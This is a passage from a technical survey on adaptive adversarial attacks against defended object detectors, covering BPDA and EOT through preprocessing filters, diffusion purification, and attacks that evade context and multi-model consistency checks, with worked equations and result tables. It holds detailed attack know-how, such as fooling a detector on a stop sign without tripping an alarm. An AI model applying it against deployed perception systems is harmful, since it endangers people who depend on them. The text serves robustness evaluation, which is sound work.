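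Image size also affects how much change an L2 budget allows, because a larger image has more colour values to spread it over. The KITTI experiments used 1,024 × 1,024 images and an L2 budget of 1, which comes to about 0.14 steps per colour value if the attack spreads it evenly. SLipSSD matched the ordinary SSD on clean images (80.0 mAP against 79.8) and kept 76.3 mAP under the vanishing attack, where SSD kept 32.7. Across all six attacks, SLipSSD's lowest score was 53.8 and SSD's was 20.9. The stricter LipSSD had a lowest score of 65.3, but its clean mAP was three points lower. The constrained detectors are clearly more robust than SSD at that budget, but they were tested on KITTI with a far smaller change per colour value than in any of the VOC experiments.

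## Attacking through input preprocessing

Adversarial training and Lipschitz constraints leave the attacker a usable gradient, but input preprocessing often does not. The defender puts a filter $g$ in front of an ordinary detector $f$, so the detector receives $g(x)$ instead of the image $x$. Developers like this defence because it needs no retraining and works with any detector. An attack that ignores the filter fails easily because the filter distorts its perturbations. The gradient through the filter may also be zero, random or very computationally demanding.

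### What filters remove and what gets through

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients with the discrete cosine transform. Each coefficient measures the strength of one pattern, and the patterns range from uniform brightness to the finest alternation between neighbouring pixels. JPEG then divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result. These numbers are larger for finer patterns, to which human eyes are less sensitive, so most of the loss occurs in those patterns.

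Suppose an attacker may change each brightness value by 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. A uniform change of this size shifts JPEG's coefficient for uniform brightness by 64, while a change in the finest pattern shifts that pattern's coefficient by about 53. With the standard brightness table at quality 25, JPEG rounds these coefficients to multiples of 32 and 198, respectively. The uniform change survives because it equals exactly two rounding intervals. The fine pattern is less than half an interval, so rounding removes it if the block contained none of that pattern before. At quality 75 the intervals are 8 and 50, and both changes survive. JPEG therefore removes particular kinds of perturbation, and an attacker who knows the quality setting can use others.

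*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) found that JPEG compression worked especially well against DeepFool, an attack on classifiers. DeepFool looks for the smallest successful perturbation, so removing even a little of that perturbation can make the attack fail. The paper also suggests that artefacts from low-quality compression confuse the model. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that strong compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place. It also cites adversarial images that Shin and Song designed to survive JPEG compression.

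Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a reduction from 8 bits to 3 as a baseline defence for classifiers. Three bits give eight levels, which lie 1/7 apart when values are scaled from 0 to 1, with seven rounding boundaries between them. An attack with a budget of 0.031 can push a value across a boundary if the value lies within 0.031 of it. If the values are evenly spread, about 43% of them (7 × 2 × 0.031) are close enough.

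A pixel value that crosses a rounding threshold moves much further than the attack's budget allows. On the 0–255 scale, 120 rounds to about 109. If the attacker raises it to 128, it rounds to about 146, so a change of 8 steps becomes one of about 36. Rounding erases the perturbation at some pixels and magnifies it at others. It also removes gentle shading from clean images, which can matter for faint or distant objects.

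Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. A 3 × 3 average shrinks a checkerboard perturbation of +8 and −8 to less than 1, but leaves a uniform change of +8 across a larger area untouched. Blurring also softens edges and can erase small objects. Resizing has a similar effect because it calculates each new pixel from several old ones. Shrinking an image discards detail that enlarging it again does not restore.

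Some defences choose the transformation at random. *Shield* (2018) compresses each 8 × 8 block at a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80, so it makes 2,704 independent choices for a 416 × 416 image. Ferrari and colleagues (2022) compress the whole image at a random quality and then restore it with neural networks. Random resizing and padding, which Athalye and colleagues broke on classifiers, changes the scale of the image and its position on the canvas.

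Learned denoisers are neural networks that reconstruct the image before detection. Many are autoencoders, which compress an image into an internal representation and rebuild it from there. *Preprocessing-based Adversarial Defense for Object Detection via Feature Filtration* (2024) trains one on both clean and attacked images. A second network, used only in training, pushes the representations of the two kinds of image towards each other. The defence improved several detectors' results on VOC under attacks absent from its training, but it lowered mAP on clean images, according to *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*. Such unseen attacks are also a much weaker test than an attack computed through the denoiser.

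A denoiser can reduce the visible noise and still leave enough to mislead the detector, because later layers amplify what remains. *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier remedy for classifiers, which trains the denoiser to restore the model's internal features instead of the pixels alone. The paper's own autoencoder uses only a pixel loss and trains only on clean images. It encodes a 400 × 400 colour image, which has 480,000 values, as a representation with 1,280,000. The design therefore doesn't force the autoencoder to discard a perturbation, apart from the detail lost when it halves the resolution.

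### Measured results on detectors

HEART's *DoD Tutorial* ("DoD" here stands for drone object detection), a guide to an open-source library for testing models, applies JPEG compression at quality 25 to images before passing them to DETR. The table compares its result with three others, including the one from Chow and colleagues that used TOG. All figures are mAP in per cent at an IoU of 0.5, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

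| Preprocessing | Detector and attack | Clean | Clean, preprocessed | Attacked | Attacked, preprocessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking from 600 to 300 pixels (Chow and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN, TOG | 67.37 | 65.33 | 2.64 | 50.15 |
| Resizing to the original size (Winter and colleagues) | DETR, AFOG | 80.3 | – | 13.23 | 66.56 |
| JPEG, quality 25 (HEART) | DETR, one PGD step | – | – | 8.5 | 27.4 |
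| Autoencoder (Song and colleagues) | YOLOv5, Perlin noise | 48.6 | – | 27.8 | 30.8 |

None of these attacks was adapted to the filter, so the last column gives loose upper bounds on robustness. Only one row shows how much the filter lowers detection accuracy on clean images.

The JPEG result comes from an especially weak attack. It took one step of size 0.01, although the budget was 0.03, and used the gradient of the undefended detector. Even so, the defended detector recovered only to 27.4. According to the tutorial, the library cannot attack the defended model directly because gradients do not pass through the compression. Its "adaptive" attack is instead a visible patch 50 pixels wide, which compression is less likely to disturb. Choosing a patch does use knowledge of the defence, but it also changes the attacker's budget. The patch is also optimised on the undefended detector, so the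 experiment does not show how well JPEG resists small perturbations designed to defeat it.

Song and colleagues attacked the detector without using its gradient, by adding Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture with a natural look, to 999 COCO images of vehicles. The noise lowered AP50 by 20.8 points, of which the autoencoder recovered 3.0. At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, the autoencoder lowered the score further, from 16.8 to 16.0, which they attribute to lost detail. They did not run clean images through the autoencoder, so the damage from the noise cannot be separated from the damage done by reconstruction. They acknowledge not testing an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. Such an attack would be easy, because an autoencoder is an ordinary network with an exact gradient.

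### AFOG and the resized image

AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient) shows how fragile an unadapted attack can be. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* introduced it in 2025 as an attack for both transformer-based and convolutional detectors. It builds the attacked image from two arrays:

$$x' = \text{Proj}\left[x + A \odot P\right]$$

Here $P$ is the perturbation, $A$ is a map of weights and $\odot$ multiplies them element by element. The attack starts with $P$ set to random values within the budget and $A$ set to 1 everywhere. It then updates both arrays from the gradient of the box and class losses, so that the weights come to emphasise the pixels where a change does most harm. This learned map improved the attack by 15.1% on average over a version without it. The paper's formulas add the gradient while its pseudocode subtracts it, so anyone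 reimplementing the attack should check that the loss moves in the intended direction.

With a perturbation budget of 0.031 and ten steps, AFOG reduced DETR from 42.1 to 4.1 mAP on COCO. Its results on newer detectors depended on the attack variant. The general attack reduced DETA, another transformer-based detector, from 62.9 to 25.6 mAP, while the vanishing version reduced it to 3.7. TOG was slightly stronger than AFOG on YOLOv3, reducing it to 0.56 mAP compared with 2.28 for AFOG.

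Winter and colleagues tested AFOG on DETR with a perturbation budget of 30/255, nearly four times the original. AFOG resizes each image before attacking it. Returning the attacked images to their original dimensions raised DETR's mAP from 13.23 to 66.56, recovering about four fifths of the loss. Winter and colleagues judged the perturbation too brittle for a benchmark of transferable attacks and left AFOG out.

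AFOG used part of its budget on detail that the original image size cannot hold, so the same figures are not evidence that resizing protects DETR. If the attack enlarges a photograph from 500 × 375 pixels to 1,067 × 800, the enlarged version has about 4.6 pixels for every original one. The attack can set each of them separately, for example by raising one and lowering its neighbour. Shrinking the image again largely cancels these opposite changes.

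The attacker can avoid this by perturbing the original photograph and treating the enlargement as part of the detector. Common resizing methods are linear, so for an enlargement $R$,

$$R(x+\delta) = R(x) + R\,\delta, \qquad \nabla_x L = R^{\top}\,\nabla_z L$$

where $z = R(x)$ is the enlarged image. The transpose $R^{\top}$ collects the gradients of all enlarged pixels that depend on one original pixel and adds them together with their weights. Opposite demands from neighbouring pixels now cancel before the attack takes its step, so it spends no budget on them. This attacker controls fewer values and might not get DETR down to 13.23, but the 66.56 gives no information about how far they would get, because no gradient in that experiment passed through the resizing.

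An evaluator who saves attacked images as JPEG files adds an unrecorded compression defence. Saving them in a lossless format avoids this, and reloading the files before measuring mAP means the result includes the small rounding error of 8-bit colour.

### BPDA: replacing a gradient that is missing

Blurring, resizing and autoencoders have exact gradients, so the attack can simply run through them. Rounding does not. For a detector behind a filter, the chain rule gives

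$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The matrix $J_g$ contains the slope of every output value of the filter with respect to every input value. For rounding, these slopes are zero almost everywhere, so the product of $J_g$ and the detector's gradient is zero, however useful that gradient is, and TOG returns the clean image.

*Shield* argued that the rounding in JPEG makes the defence hard to optimise against, and Song and colleagues still made a similar claim in 2025. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) avoids the problem. The attacker runs the real filter forwards and replaces only its slopes, using a smooth function $h$ that behaves roughly like $g$:

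$$\nabla_x L \approx J_h(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

If the filter returns an image close to its input, the simplest choice is $h(x) = x$. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the approximate gradient is the detector's gradient at the filtered image. A static attack instead uses the gradient at the unfiltered image. The approximation uses $h$ only in the backward pass, because using it in the forward pass too would attack a system other than the deployed one.

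The eight-level example shows why a slope of 1 is reasonable for a function whose true slope is zero. If the values are evenly spread and the attacker raises each by 0.031, then 0.031 × 7, or about 22%, cross a boundary, and each of these moves by 1/7. The average movement is 0.22 × 1/7, or 0.031 again. Rounding therefore passes on the full size of a realistic change on average, even though it doesn't respond to an infinitely small one. The 43% above is twice as large because it counts values that could cross in either direction.

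The exact spacing of the levels affects what an attacker can do. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* gives a formula with a multiplier of 8 instead of 7. Code that multiplies by 8, rounds and divides by 8 produces nine levels, and about 50% of the values can then cross a boundary. The attack should therefore call the defender's own code in the forward pass rather than reimplement it from the paper's description.

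The identity is a poor stand-in for strong JPEG compression. It assigns the same slope to all 64 coefficients, so the attack keeps spending its budget on fine patterns that the rounding erases. A better stand-in keeps the cosine transform and the table, and replaces only the rounding of each scaled coefficient $u$ with

$$\tilde{r}(u) = \text{round}(u) + \big(u - \text{round}(u)\big)^3$$

The slope of this function is $3(u-\text{round}(u))^2$, which is 0.75 just beside a rounding boundary and 0 exactly on a level. The attack therefore concentrates on coefficients close enough to a boundary to push across. Coefficients on a level receive no gradient, so the attacker should start from a random point and also try using the identity function for the gradient.

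To test a stand-in for the filter, the evaluator can take one step along the stand-in's gradient and measure the loss through the real filter. If random steps of the same size do just as well, the gradient gives no useful direction.

### EOT: averaging over random draws

A random filter $g_r$ has a different gradient for every draw $r$. An attack that uses one draw per step partly fits its perturbation to that draw, and the deployed system will use another. EOT (expectation over transformation) instead minimises the average loss over the defence's own distribution of draws:

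$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_r\left[L\big(f(g_r(x+\delta))\big)\right]$$

Since the distribution of $r$ does not depend on the image, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. The attacker estimates it from $K$ independent draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x L] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f(g_{r_k}(x))\big)$$

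If the gradient at one colour value has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from draw to draw, the average of $K$ draws has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. Sixteen draws cut the noise to a quarter but take 16 times as much computation as one. The attacker needs 64 draws to halve the noise again.

TOG uses only the sign of the gradient, so noise affects a step only when it reverses that sign. Suppose the true average gradient at one colour value is 0.5, the standard deviation is 1 and the noise is normally distributed. A single draw gives the wrong sign about 31% of the time. Averaging 16 draws reduces this to about 2%. Colour values with a weaker average gradient need more draws, but changing them affects the loss less.

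The attacker can average gradients over random draws of the transformation without listing every possibility. *Shield* has $4^{2704}$ combinations of block qualities for a 416 × 416 image, but the error of the average depends on how much the gradient varies between draws, not on the number of combinations. The attacker still needs BPDA for the rounding inside each block, because gradients that are all zero average to zero.

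At the speed Chow and colleagues measured for TOG on YOLOv3-MobileNet, 50 steps with 16 draws each would take about 30 seconds per image, not counting the filter's running time. That is about four hours for 500 images or 41 hours for the VOC test set. The evaluator should measure mAP on new draws, because the attack looks stronger than it is on the draws used to create it.

### Moving the target boxes

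EOT comes from work on image classifiers, where a cat remains a cat after the defence shifts the picture. A detector's correct answer also includes positions, so a transformation that moves or scales the image changes the answer. If the defence scales the image by $s$ and then adds $p_x$ pixels on the left and $p_y$ at the top, a target box has to change as follows:

$$T_r(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2) = (s x_1 + p_x,\; s y_1 + p_y,\; s x_2 + p_x,\; s y_2 + p_y)$$

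If a dog's box runs from (100, 100) to (200, 200), and the defence scales the image to 75% and adds 60 pixels on the left and 30 at the top, the new box runs from (135, 105) to (210, 180). The two boxes have an IoU of only 0.45, so if the attacker doesn't move the target box too, even a perfectly placed detection counts as wrong. The gradient is then based partly on a position the dog no longer occupies, and the next draw moves the dog again. Averaging 16 such gradients doesn't correct the error, because all 16 used the wrong target.

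Only some TOG variants require moving boxes. The untargeted and mislabelling attacks do, as does the fabrication attack in the technical report. Vanishing and the conference paper's version of fabrication use an empty list, so they have no boxes to move. A defender who tests only the vanishing attack would therefore not notice a mistake in the code that moves the boxes. Such a mistake might also lead an evaluator to conclude wrongly that mislabelling is harder than vanishing.

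Other transformations need their own rules for updating the boxes. A horizontal flip turns $x$ into the image width minus $x$ and swaps each box's left and right edges. After a crop, the attacker has to trim boxes that cross the new border and remove those that lie outside it. The code must also reassign the transformed boxes to candidates after every random draw. In YOLOv3, scaling can move an object to another cell or to another of the three grids. In DETR, it can change which output the loss matches to each object.

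The defended system should convert its predicted boxes back to the coordinates of the original image before the evaluator compares them with the true boxes. Without this conversion, mAP collapses even on clean images, and the attack appears to succeed even if it has no effect. Measuring the defended system's mAP on clean images before attacking it exposes the error.

### The complete TOG update

With BPDA, EOT and moving boxes included, one TOG step becomes

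$$x'_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\left[x'_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_{h_{r_k}}(x'_t)^{\top}\; \nabla_z L^*\big(z,\, T_{r_k}(O^*)\big)\Big|_{z=g_{r_k}(x'_t)}\right)\right]$$

where $O^*$ and $L^*$ are the target list and loss of the chosen variant. Variants that raise their loss add the step instead of subtracting it. The attacker carries out each step in this order:

1. Draw $K$ sets of random values from the defence's distribution.
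2. For each set, run the real filter on the current image and move the target boxes to match.
3. Calculate the detector's loss and its gradient with respect to the filtered image.
4. Carry that gradient back to the unfiltered image, using exact slopes where they exist and the stand-in where they don't.
5. Average the $K$ gradients, take one step and clip the result to the budget.

The attack clips the image that the attacker submits, not the filtered version. For bit-depth reduction, clipping after the filter would prevent the large jumps in pixel values that make the attack work. If the filter is not random, one draw is enough, and if it is differentiable, $h$ is the filter itself.

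The advice about clean detections, early stopping and step sizes for retrained detectors also applies to input preprocessing. If the evaluator keeps early stopping to save time, the attack should have to succeed on several new draws of the random preprocessing before it stops.

The same structure works with other losses. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) presents attacks that directly target the attention mechanism in DETR and DINO. According to the paper, AFOG disrupts this mechanism only as a side effect of raising the detection loss. To test a filter in front of a transformer-based detector, an evaluator could replace $L^*$ with a loss that targets attention and leave the treatment of the filter unchanged.

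### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing random noise in many small steps. Diffusion purification uses such a model as a filter. It first adds noise to the possibly attacked image,

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{a}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise and $a$ is between 0 and 1, and then lets the model remove the noise. With $a = 0.9$ and colour values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 permits, so the noise largely drowns the perturbation. It drowns fine detail in the scene as well. The model fills in something plausible, which may not be the distant pedestrian who was there before.

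Many purifiers add noise during denoising as well as before it, so their output varies from run to run. To compute an exact gradient, the attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step, using the same random values as in the forward pass. This takes a lot of memory unless the code stores only the intermediate images and recomputes the rest. With 100 denoising steps, 50 attack steps and 16 random draws per attack step, attacking one image requires 80,000 forward passes through the denoising network and 80,000 backward passes.

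BPDA could avoid the long chain, but it needs a stand-in that predicts how the purifier responds. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that used a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, as the stand-in for a purifier that protects a classifier. The experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours, much of it spent generating pairs of input and output images to train the U-Net. The attack failed, and the computing time ruled out further experiments with the U-Net. *Keep It Real* suggests that the U-Net may have been unable to capture the large differences between the purifier's outputs for the same image. A second attack on diffusion-based purification succeeded after two days on two A100 graphics cards, or 96 GPU hours. The paper also mentions a weaker defence with only nine diffusion steps, so the two attacks may have faced purifiers of different strength. The first failure is still poor evidence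 of robustness, despite the 2,000 GPU hours, because an inaccurate stand-in can make an attack fail even when the defence is weak.

Early robustness claims for diffusion purifiers on classifiers had similar problems, and later evaluations with stronger gradients revised them downwards. Weak tests still appear. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) averages its results over five random seeds but follows the non-adaptive setting of DiffPure, an early diffusion purifier. Repeating a static attack with new seeds makes the average more precise but does not make the attack stronger.

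*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a blurring stage written with in-place operations, which overwrite values needed to calculate the gradient. The paper credits this with a large improvement in robust accuracy under white-box attack. But the blur itself has an exact gradient, so a white-box attacker can rewrite it without in-place operations and differentiate through that version. Until someone tests this attack, the improvement is better explained by gradient masking than by robustness.

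Few tests on detectors use gradients through the whole purification chain. One likely reason is the amount of computation required. Many classifier tests use CIFAR-10 images of 32 × 32 pixels, whereas a 416 × 416 detector input has 169 times as many pixels. An evaluator can still start with perhaps 50 images and a shortened denoising chain whose exact gradient fits in memory, then run the resulting adversarial images through the full purifier with new noise. If mAP falls sharply, the robustness claim is refuted for those images. If it doesn't, the shortened chain may have approximated the full one poorly. The next test should then use the full chain on a few images, with enough noise draws that the signs of the averaged gradient stop changing between repeats.

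## Attacking consistency checks and fused detectors

Consistency checks and fused detectors compare several pieces of evidence about the same scene, whereas preprocessing tries to remove a perturbation before it reaches the detector. If an attack makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the junction around the sign still looks like a junction, and a second model may still report a stop sign. The attacker therefore needs one perturbation that fools the detector and also passes these comparisons, which a static attack is not designed to do.

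### Checking objects against their context

In *Connecting the Dots* (2020), Li, Zhu and colleagues (a different group from the one that broke RobustDet) added a context check called SCEME to Faster R-CNN. SCEME connects every proposed region to every other region and to the scene as a whole. Small recurrent networks then update each region's features with information from the rest. They do this through gates, which are vectors that control how much of the incoming information gets through. SCEME combines a region's features $r$ with four gate vectors into a context profile:

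$$x = [\,r,\ \gamma_{u1},\ \gamma_{u2},\ \gamma_{r1},\ \gamma_{r2}\,]$$

Each class has its own autoencoder, trained only on profiles from clean images. When the detector labels a region "speed-limit sign", the autoencoder for that class reconstructs the region's profile. If the region is actually a stop sign at a junction, its profile doesn't fit the class, so the reconstruction error is high and SCEME raises an alarm. Another autoencoder, for the background class, is used to detect hidden objects.

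The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region has a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Attack on one object | VOC, features only | VOC, full profile | COCO, features only | COCO, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
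| Hiding | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| False object | 0.828 | 0.869 | 0.810 | 0.886 |

The gates add almost nothing against hiding attacks, which the region's own features already give away. (Those features do contain some context, because deep layers cover most of the image.)

Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full access to Faster R-CNN but did not take SCEME into account and changed only pixels inside the target object's box. They argued that a context-based defence is not sensitive to how the perturbation was made, but this holds only as long as the perturbation does not change the context.

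### Comparing a detector with a segmentation model

Many driving systems run several vision models on each camera image. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Chen, Monteuuis and Petit of Qualcomm compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two detections match if their boxes have an IoU of at least about 0.5 and their labels agree. With $m$ matches, $N_{\text{det}}$ objects from the detector and $N_{\text{seg}}$ from the segmentation model, their consistency score simplifies to

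$$C = \frac{2m}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

The system raises an alarm if $C$ falls below a threshold. The check needs no attacked images for training.

The experiments used 1,000 street scenes from the BDD100K dataset and 30 pairs of models. A 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 targeted one model in each pair. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. Surprisingly, the best pairs were those with the most similar models, which had related designs and ResNet backbones. The perturbation transferred well between these models but caused different false detections in each, so their outputs differed more than if the attack had fooled only one model.

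Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the check. Their joint attack raised the sum of both models' losses, and their adaptive attack added a term for agreement between the models:

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
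| Both (joint) | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with agreement term (adaptive) | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Fooling both models was therefore easy, but making them wrong in the same way was harder. The check still had an AUC of 0.95 against the strongest adaptive attack reported. An obvious weakness of this attack is that it raises both losses on the true objects, which lets each model fail in its own way, and then tries to make their outputs agree again.

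TOG's targeted losses allow a more direct attack. The attacker can choose one false list of objects $O^*$ and lower both models' losses against it, so if the attack succeeds on both models, their outputs agree. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attack did not do this, and they acknowledge that its loss could be improved.

### Fusing several detectors

Chow and colleagues, who developed TOG, noticed that its attacks affected different detectors differently, and ended their technical report by announcing work on ensembles of diverse detectors. Chow and Liu (2021) presented the resulting fusion defence, FUSE, in *Robust Object Detection Fusion against Deception*. FUSE combines objectness, boxes and class labels in turn, and also trains detectors jointly to make them more diverse. In the abstract, Chow and Liu report tests on eleven detectors and two datasets, and claim strong robustness even to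 adversarial patches, but they give no figures and do not mention an attacker who knows about the fusion.

The code page of DiSL, the laboratory behind TOG and FUSE, gives an example of the detections that fusion has to reconcile. Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and YOLOv3 all detect a train, with confidences of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98. SSD512 also detects a potted plant at 0.24, and YOLOv3 detects two people and a car at 0.07 or less. Each pair of train boxes has an IoU of at least 0.57. A majority vote would keep the train and discard the other four detections, since each comes from only one model.

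*Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2023) tests a related voting method. It groups same-class boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 and keeps a group if at least half of the detectors contributed to it. A weighted average then sets the final box. Wu and colleagues attacked one detector at a time on 500 VOC images with a budget of 8/255. The fused system scored 85.98 mAP on clean images.

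| Detector attacked | Its clean mAP | Its mAP, vanishing | Its mAP, mislabelling | Fused mAP, vanishing | Fused mAP, mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 73.11 | 31.23 | 1.20 | 67.55 | 65.93 |
| Faster R-CNN | 80.06 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 81.23 | 82.29 |
| YOLOv3 | 82.98 | 1.24 | 3.15 | 75.88 | 76.15 |

Wu and colleagues reported high fused scores, but they assumed that the attacker has access to only one of the three detectors. The other two faced only a transfer attack, and TOG transfers poorly between unrelated models. The vanishing attack on SSD512 was also unusually weak, leaving an mAP of 31.23, compared with 9.90 in TOG's technical report at almost the same budget.

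The voting rule also matters. With only SSD512 and YOLOv3 in the ensemble, mAP under the mislabelling attack fell to 40.00. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the pair's lower diversity. Another possible cause is that SSD512 alone makes up half of the ensemble, so all its false labels pass the vote. With all three detectors, replacing the vote with ordinary NMS gave 44.15 mAP, more than 20 points below the voting method.

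### Writing one objective for the whole system

To attack a detector with a consistency check, the attacker adds a penalty for exceeding the check's threshold:

$$L_{\text{joint}}(x') = L_{\text{attack}}(x') + \lambda \max\big(c(x') - \tau + \kappa,\ 0\big)$$

Here $c$ is the alarm score, $\tau$ is the threshold, $\kappa$ is a small safety margin and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. A consistency score $C$ triggers the alarm when it is low, so $c$ can be $1 - C$. The penalty is zero once the alarm score is at least $\kappa$ below $\tau$.

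With fused detectors, the attacker sums the losses of all $N$ members, using the same target list for each:

$$L_{\text{fused}}(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_i(x', O^*)$$

Wu and colleagues formulate an untargeted version of this attack in their mathematical analysis but do not test it in their experiments. If the fused detectors resize the image differently, each detector's gradient must be computed through its own resizing step. Each attack step requires one gradient per detector, so attacking three detectors takes roughly three times as much computation as attacking one.

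Attackers have used such objectives against image classifiers for years. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images by constructing new loss functions. SCEME's developers cite that paper for a different point, that many of those methods work only on small, simple datasets.

TOG uses only the sign of the gradient, so the penalty's weight $\lambda$ matters only where the attack loss and the penalty have gradients of opposite sign. Suppose the attack loss has a slope of 0.2 at one colour value and the penalty has a slope of −0.01. With $\lambda = 1$ the sum is 0.19, so the step is the same as it would be without the penalty. With $\lambda = 30$ the sum is −0.1, so the penalty reverses the step. The terms can be on very different scales, which is why Chen and colleagues had to give their agreement term a weight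 of 0.995 and the two model losses 0.005, a ratio of 199 to 1.

No single weight $\lambda$ suits every image, so the attacker can raise it when the alarm persists, lower it when the detections stop changing, and save any image that changes the detections without triggering the alarm. Dividing each gradient by its length before weighting it makes a suitable $\lambda$ easier to find.

**Conflicting gradients.** Sometimes a step that helps the attack also raises the alarm score. Suppose that at two colour values the attack loss has the gradient $a = (1, 1)$ and the alarm score has $b = (-2, 1)$. A step along $-a$ lowers the loss but raises the alarm score. The attacker can remove the conflicting part:

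$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\, b = (0.6,\ 1.2)$$

A small step along $-a'$ still lowers the loss and leaves the alarm score unchanged. However, the sign function turns both $a$ and $a'$ into $(1, 1)$, which brings the conflict back. This correction therefore needs steps proportional to the gradient, with clipping to the L∞ budget afterwards.

**One term at a time.** The attacker can also lower the attack loss and the alarm score in separate steps, which avoids having to choose a weight between them. Tramèr and colleagues did this against the classifier with one adversarial-image detector per class. Each step lowers the attack loss if the detections have not yet changed as intended, and otherwise lowers the alarm score. The image may alternate between these two cases, so the attack should use small steps near the end and test every intermediate image on the complete system.

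All of these methods need a usable gradient from the check. SCEME's reconstruction error has one, but the multi-task score counts matching boxes after NMS, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues replaced this score with the cosine similarity between the two models' proposals before NMS. A replacement like this can improve without producing more matching boxes, so an evaluator should plot it alongside the real score over the course of the attack, and change the replacement if the two don't improve together.

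### Changing the scene to match the false object

In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), who included several of SCEME's developers, attacked SCEME with full knowledge of the defence. They started from a weighted sum of a detection loss and SCEME's reconstruction errors, but could not optimise it directly for two reasons. The predicted class determines which autoencoder checks a region, so the loss can change abruptly during the attack. SCEME's autoencoders were also implemented separately from the detector, so no gradient flowed between them.

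They therefore split the attack into three stages:

1. Perturb the image until the target object gets the chosen false label, while all other objects keep their true labels.
2. Extract the context profiles from this image and adjust them directly, without touching the image, so that the autoencoders reconstruct them well.
3. Perturb the image further so that its real profiles move towards the adjusted ones, with a classification loss that keeps the labels in place.

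The attack used an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, with ten steps for the first stage and one for each of the others.

Yin and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 10% of clean images raised an alarm. They reported a fooling rate, which is the share of attacks that changed the detection as intended, and a bypass rate, which is the share of *those* attacks that raised no alarm. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that succeeded completely:

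| Dataset and goal | Fooling rate, static | Fooling rate, adaptive | Bypass rate, static | Bypass rate, adaptive | Complete success, static | Complete success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, mislabelling | 97.0% | 88.6% | 19.9% | 90.5% | 19% | 80% |
| VOC, hiding | 98.6% | 98.6% | 30.1% | 87.2% | 30% | 86% |
| VOC, false object | 90.5% | 68.2% | 43.6% | 96.4% | 39% | 66% |
| COCO, mislabelling | 93.1% | 86.9% | 11.9% | 83.7% | 11% | 73% |
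| COCO, hiding | 97.3% | 90.8% | 11.2% | 75.5% | 11% | 69% |
| COCO, false object | 78.1% | 66.4% | 19.4% | 86.1% | 15% | 57% |

On COCO, SCEME stopped more than 80% of static attacks but fewer than half of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attack could probably succeed more often, because it used only two of its twelve steps against SCEME. All of SCEME's parts are neural networks, so an attacker could also connect them to the detector and optimise against the whole system at once. In a targeted attack, the attacker knows the false class in advance, and therefore which autoencoder SCEME will use for the target object.

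The attack sometimes altered the surroundings in recognisable ways. To turn a car into a television, it also made the detector report part of the car park as a table. When it turned a car into a bicycle, a person appeared over the bicycle. These extra objects resulted from lowering the reconstruction error and were not specified in the attack.

An attacker does not need SCEME's weights. Yin and colleagues trained their own copy of the detector and autoencoders on different images of the same kind, and computed the perturbations on the copy. On VOC the bypass rates hardly changed. The rates of complete success were about the same as with full access for mislabelling (81%) and false objects (66%), but fell from 86% to 74% for hiding. The copy had the same architecture, which makes transfer easier. Winter and colleagues describe a later black-box attack, CAA, that combines several substitute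 models and takes account of which objects usually appear together and where.

### Scoring at a fixed false-alarm rate

An attack on a detector protected by a consistency check succeeds only if it changes the detections without raising an alarm. The evaluator has to set the check's alarm threshold before scoring the attack, because a check that flags every image would stop every attack.

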